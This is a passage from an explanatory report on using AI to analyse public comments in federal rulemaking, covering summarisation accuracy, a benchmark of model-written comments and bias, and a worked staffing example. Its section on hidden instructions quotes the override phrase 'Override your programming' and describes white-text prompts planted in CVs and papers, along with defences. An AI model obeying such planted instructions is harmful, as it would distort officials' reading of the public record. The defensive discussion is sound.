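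Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on AI chatbots for Meta in October 2023, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, majorities accepted that chatbots could draw on a user's past conversations and behave in human-like ways, as long as users knew about it. The poll was more about how companies should design chatbots than what the law should require, and Meta sells the technology. A government using this method for AI rules should have people on different sides of the debate check the briefing materials.

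These methods also miss people who decline the invitation or can't spare a weekend, and a few dozen randomly chosen citizens are unlikely to include anyone who knows how frontier models fail. The methods work well for learning what the public wants, but an open docket is better for learning facts the agency doesn't know.

### Letting AI sort the comments

At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to *DOCKET*. The attraction is speed, which a Microsoft employee demonstrated in 2025 on the responses to the AI Action Plan. *Listening at Scale* (Meyers, 2025) describes how OpenAI models summarised and scored more than 10,000 responses, totalling 4.5 million words, in about 90 minutes. Meyers estimated that one person would need nine or ten weeks to read them.

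Models are good at telling which side a comment is on but much worse at identifying its main argument. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,260 comments about what food shops must stock if they accept federal food aid. In a sample of 150 comments, the models agreed with a human reader on support or opposition 91 to 96 percent of the time. They agreed on the main argument, chosen from a list of 17, only 41 to 70 percent of the time. Some mismatches may be reasonable alternative readings, since many comments make several points.

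The label a model gives a comment can still affect the rule. A convenience store worker complained that minimum stock levels would make perishable food spoil. One model filed this under inventory waste and others under the burden on small businesses. An official who saw only the second label might offer small shops more time to comply, which wouldn't stop the food from spoiling.

Najera and colleagues suggest running several models and having people read the comments the models disagree on. In their test, all four models agreed on only 30 percent of the comments even with the list of arguments, so people would still need to read the other 70 percent. The method improves accuracy more than it saves work. Comparing labels also helped the human reader, who revised 21 of 40 labels after seeing the models' answers.

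*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions and found that the models' summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that the order of the comments also affects the summary. An agency can test for this by shuffling the comments and running the model again.

### The DOCKET benchmark

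The *DOCKET* researchers, most of them at Stanford, also built a benchmark from 558 federal dockets. They gave language models a proposed rule, asked how it should change, and compared the answers with what real commenters had said.

Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched a claim in a real comment, although their style and framing were much closer to those of real comments. About 60 percent of GPT-5 mini's claims were procedural, compared with 16 percent of people's. Fewer than 1 percent drew on personal experience, compared with nearly 6 percent of people's. The models rarely opposed a proposal outright.

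Most of the models agreed more often with government or industry commenters than with any other group, and least often with labour unions. When GPT-5 addressed the same point as a real commenter, it agreed with industry 68 percent of the time and with unions 61 percent. The gap was wider for Meta's Llama 3.3, which agreed with government commenters 47 percent of the time and with unions 26 percent. Other human commenters also agreed with unions relatively rarely, so part of the gap reflects the unions' unusual positions. Telling a model to write as a union member did little to close the gap.

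The benchmark measures how models write comments, whereas a model writing a summary can draw on the real ones. The researchers' fear that a summary would drift towards the typical lawyer's view is therefore reasonable but untested. The results are a stronger argument against replacing a consultation with simulated citizens. They also give fraudsters some reason to expect that fake comments will pass as real, since the models were best at sounding like real commenters.

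### Instructions hidden in comments

A commenter can try to manipulate the model that reads the docket. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to summarise five people's views on Scottish independence. One participant wrote "Override your programming" and told the model to explain the benefits of leaving the United Kingdom. The paper also covers subtler methods, such as fake expert endorsements and invented statistics, which a filter for commands would miss.

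A public comment can contain an instruction to an AI model that human readers can't see, for example in white text on a white page. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a tool for finding hidden prompts, reports them in academic papers, CVs and theses. Most of those in CVs were instructions to recommend the candidate. One in a paper was meant to catch reviewers who used AI, so a hidden instruction in a public comment could be a fraud, a test or a protest.

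*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes cleaning up each document before the model reads it and flagging suspected instructions. An agency could also compare the text visible on the page with the text its software extracts. If the model processes each comment separately, a planted command can distort that comment's label but not the summary of the whole docket. None of these defences is complete, so a person should check any important conclusion.

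### When the model's maker has a stake

If an agency used an OpenAI model to summarise comments on regulating OpenAI, the company's product would influence which criticisms officials saw. Researchers have measured a small bias in how models treat their makers, but even a small bias could matter if it affected thousands of comments, whether or not anyone intended it.

Meyers's demonstration shows how ordinary choices can affect the result. He had the models rate each comment for factual accuracy and argument quality. When he noticed that many individuals scored very low, he added a "passion" score so that he wouldn't screen them out by accident. He also used OpenAI's o1 to judge several OpenAI models, including o1 itself. That was adequate for a quick demonstration, but an official analysis would need human judges.

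An agency can reduce the conflict of interest by using models from competing developers and at least one that it runs itself. It can also replace company names in the comments with neutral labels and see whether the summaries change. Competing developers may still share an interest in lighter regulation, so staff should personally read a random sample of comments that criticise the industry.

The agency should publish which models and versions it used and the instructions it gave them. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) argues that the wording of instructions can shift which considerations seem relevant. Caputo proposes a public dossier on each AI system that contributes to an official decision, including how the agency tested it. Such records could also help the agency in court. Former federal officials have warned that judges may overturn actions associated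 with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

### A worked example: 20,000 comments on frontier AI

Suppose a federal agency asks for comments on rules for the most advanced AI models and expects 20,000 submissions, of which 12,000 will be copies of a few form letters and 8,000 will be distinct. Assume also that 1,000 of the 20,000 will be anonymous.

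Before opening the docket, the agency publishes its policy on suspect comments and asks specific questions, such as what a safety test costs and which failures developers have seen. It also commissions a random-sample survey, so nobody needs to treat the docket as a poll. If the survey shows that people are torn, the agency can add a deliberative poll.

The form includes a check that the commenter is human, an email confirmation and a question about sponsors. People can choose whether to verify their identity, and they can comment anonymously or by post. Organisers of mass campaigns register, name their main funders and keep a record of each signer's consent.

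After the deadline, software groups the form letters and staff read every distinct comment. Two AI models from competing developers also label the comments, mainly to help staff find arguments they missed. The work is manageable if staff work 40-hour weeks.

| Task | Assumption | Weeks of one person's work |
|---|---|---|
| Read the 8,000 distinct comments and note their arguments | About 450 words each, at half Meyers's reading speed | 16 |
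| Contact 400 randomly chosen named senders | 20 minutes each | 3 |
| Check the models' labels | Two people label 300 comments, at five minutes each | 1 |
| Verify the 100 most important factual claims | Three hours each | 8 |

That comes to 28 weeks for one person, or less than six for a team of five. For rules this important, the agency doesn't need to use a model to read the comments. In a docket of 93 comments, staff could contact every named sender in a few days.

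Suppose staff reach 340 of the 400 senders and 17 deny having sent a comment. If all 60 people they couldn't reach were genuine senders, about 4 percent of the sample was unauthorised. If none were, the figure is 19 percent. Across 19,000 named comments, that is roughly 800 to 3,700 unauthorised comments, before allowing for sampling error. The agency should publish the range and check whether the 17 comments share a source. If most came through one organiser, staff can check the rest of that organiser's comments.

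In its decision, the agency then answers each significant argument once. It reports how many comments were duplicates, how many it set aside and why, and it lets the senders object.

A small campaign could still go undetected. If a firm invented forty residents, there would be a 43 percent chance that none would be in the sample of 400. Any who were sampled would probably never answer, so they would look like the other people staff couldn't reach. But their letters would have little influence, because the agency isn't counting votes.

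Real people who sent letters written by a hidden sponsor would pass every check if the organiser lied about its funders. Some whistleblowers would stay silent even with the option to stay anonymous. Companies could still make their case to officials in private meetings.

False technical evidence is the most serious remaining risk. A real company could submit an inflated estimate of the cost of safety testing and say that the supporting contracts are confidential. Staff could confirm that the company exists and stands by its comment, but they would need access to its accounts to check the figure.
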